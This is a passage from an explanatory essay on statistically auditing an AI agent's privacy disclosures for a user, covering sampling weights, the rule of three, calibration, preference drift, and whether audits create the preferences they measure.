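The user should judge the cases before she sees the rule, because otherwise she might apply the rule instead of saying what she wants. The audit also has to show her sensitive facts again, so she should be able to do it in private. The developer needs only the counts, so it doesn't need to keep the emails.

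A purely random sample would consist mostly of harmless messages. Suppose the agent made 1,000 decisions, of which 950 were routine and 50 involved health or money. The developer audits 30 of each and finds no errors among the routine ones and three among the sensitive ones. Dividing three errors by 60 cases gives 5%, but this greatly exaggerates the overall rate because the sample contained far too many sensitive cases. The correct estimate weights each kind by how common it is:

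0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%

Both results are worth reporting. The agent is rarely wrong overall, but it may be wrong in one sensitive case out of ten.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a user reviews 60 randomly chosen disclosures and objects to none. The agent may still be making mistakes that the sample missed. If it makes an unwanted disclosure with probability p each time, the chance of seeing none in 60 independent cases is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence:

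p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives nearly the same answer. With no errors in n cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 60 cases, that limit is 5%. An agent that makes 1,000 disclosures a year could pass the audit and still make about 50 that the user doesn't want.

To lower the upper limit on the true rate of unwanted disclosure to 1%, the user would have to review about 300 disclosures without objecting to any, which few people would do. Only disclosures count toward this limit. If the agent had withheld the information in 40 of the 60 cases, only the other 20 would count, and the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

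The calculation assumes the cases are independent, which they often aren't. Sixty emails to one client under one rule are closer to a single test repeated 60 times than to 60 separate tests. A varied sample shows more about how the agent handles unfamiliar situations.

Pooling reviews across users gives a larger sample but can hide the users the agent serves badly. Suppose 100 users each review 60 disclosures, and the agent makes no mistakes for 98 of them but is wrong half the time for the other two. The pooled error rate is then only 60 out of 6,000, or 1%.

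The users whose preferences an agent misjudges may have something in common. *Taste for Privacy* (Lovato, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) asked 782 American college students how comfortable they were sharing identifying information with 17 kinds of recipient, and collected 2,912 responses over seven survey periods. Women were less comfortable than men sharing with co-workers and medical professionals. People of colour were less comfortable sharing with employers, police and financial institutions, and LGBTQ+ students were less comfortable sharing with relatives, neighbours, police and the government. An agent that treated everyone as average would tend to disclose more than people in these groups would want.

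Language models make a similar error. *PrivacySIM* tested four leading models without giving them any information about the person whose answers they were predicting. They matched 39.9% of answers from people with moderate privacy concern and AI experience, but about 34% from the most concerned. Developers should therefore compare error rates across groups, but they should not use a person's group to decide what that person's agent may reveal. The comparison is reliable only if each group, including small ones, has enough audited cases.

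### Calibration and drift

The decision rule needs reliable probabilities. An agent is *calibrated* if users endorse about 90% of the disclosures it gives a 90% probability, and likewise at other levels. To test this, the developer sorts audited cases by the agent's stated probability, including cases where it decided not to share. The figures in this table are invented.

| Agent's average probability that the user would endorse sharing | Cases | Endorsed |
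|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| 87% | 50 | 43 (86%) |
| 65% | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| 20% | 40 | 9 (23%) |

This agent is well calibrated except when it is most confident. If the 98% estimate were correct, five or more refusals among 50 independent cases would happen only about 0.3% of the time. With the losses used earlier for the client email, this overconfidence would make the agent say "a medical appointment" when it should say "a conflict".

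Users may have made some of the five refusals by mistake. If users depart from their own usual answer 6% of the time, as Keswani and colleagues' participants did on the easiest choices, an agent that knew their preferences perfectly would still appear wrong in about three of 50 cases. The developer should ask again about a random selection of cases, because asking again only about the refusals would correct mistaken refusals but not mistaken endorsements.

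Calibration can also look perfect across users but be wrong for each of them. Suppose the agent predicts an 85% chance that any user would endorse a certain kind of disclosure, but half of its users would endorse every such disclosure and the other half only 70% of them. The average endorsement rate is 85%, which matches the prediction. Most users won't review enough cases to fill a calibration table of their own, but the developer can still check whether the agent is consistently too confident about a particular user.

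*Drift* is a gradual change in what the user wants. To detect it, the agent needs to know how often her answers vary when nothing has changed. It could ask her 20 questions, repeat them a little later in the same session, and ask them again six weeks afterwards. Suppose two answers out of 20 differ within the session, a rate of 10%. If three differ after six weeks, the agent has no reason to suspect drift, because chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time. Seven changes would be very unusual, with a probability of about 0.2%. (This treats the 10% as exact, and 20 questions give only a rough estimate of it.)

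If a user's answers mostly shift towards disclosing less, she has probably become more guarded, because careless answers should move both ways. The agent should then ask her what changed before it rewrites the rule. Keswani and colleagues found that some people's later choices seemed to depend on fewer features of the patients. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. The researchers conclude that neither the earlier nor the later answer is automatically the right one to follow.

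### Whether reflection reveals preferences or creates them

A serious objection to treating informed agreement as the best evidence is that the audit may help create the preference it is meant to measure. The user may never have had a view about whether this client should hear the word "medical", and may form one only when the agent presents her with a rule, a list of recipients and several possible consequences.

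The experiment by Zhang, Guo and Li gives the objection some support. The share of participants who mentioned a privacy concern about the agent rose from 15.3% before they saw the agent's draft and the list of sensitive items to 36.7% afterwards. The researchers treat the later harm ratings as the participants' informed preferences and argue that an agent should follow these rather than people's behaviour. But they asked how harmful each disclosure would be without asking participants to rate its benefits in the same way, and the question itself may have made people think of harm.

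One reply is that a preference can be the user's own even if it didn't exist beforehand. People often work out what they want by thinking about a case. We don't treat a patient's consent to surgery as invalid because she had no opinion about the operation until a doctor explained it. Her consent depends on whether she understood the choice and was free to decide either way. Similarly, a click that a user makes without noticing the word "medical" represents her wishes less well than a choice she has thought through, even if nobody influenced the click.

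Reflection doesn't always make people more cautious. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, participants examined inferences about their own lives and were mostly curious, and some wanted to keep using the tool.

This reply works best for future decisions. If the user forms a preference during the audit, the agent has a good reason to follow it from then on, but last month's email may not have been a mistake by the standards she had then. A developer who counts every such email as an error will overstate how badly the agent read her. Crediting the agent because she agreed with its rule is also risky, since her agreement may reflect how persuasive the explanation was.

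The developer can test how much the audit influences users' answers by showing half of them, chosen at random, the benefits of a disclosure first and the other half the harms first. If the two groups give similar answers, the order has little effect on them. The developer could also ask the same user again weeks later with the order reversed. An answer that stays the same is a sounder basis for a rule, although the user may simply remember what she said and want to be consistent.

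If her answer keeps changing with how the question is presented, asking more questions won't uncover a hidden preference. The agent should record that she has no settled preference about telling clients, and keep saying "a conflict" unless she decides otherwise.
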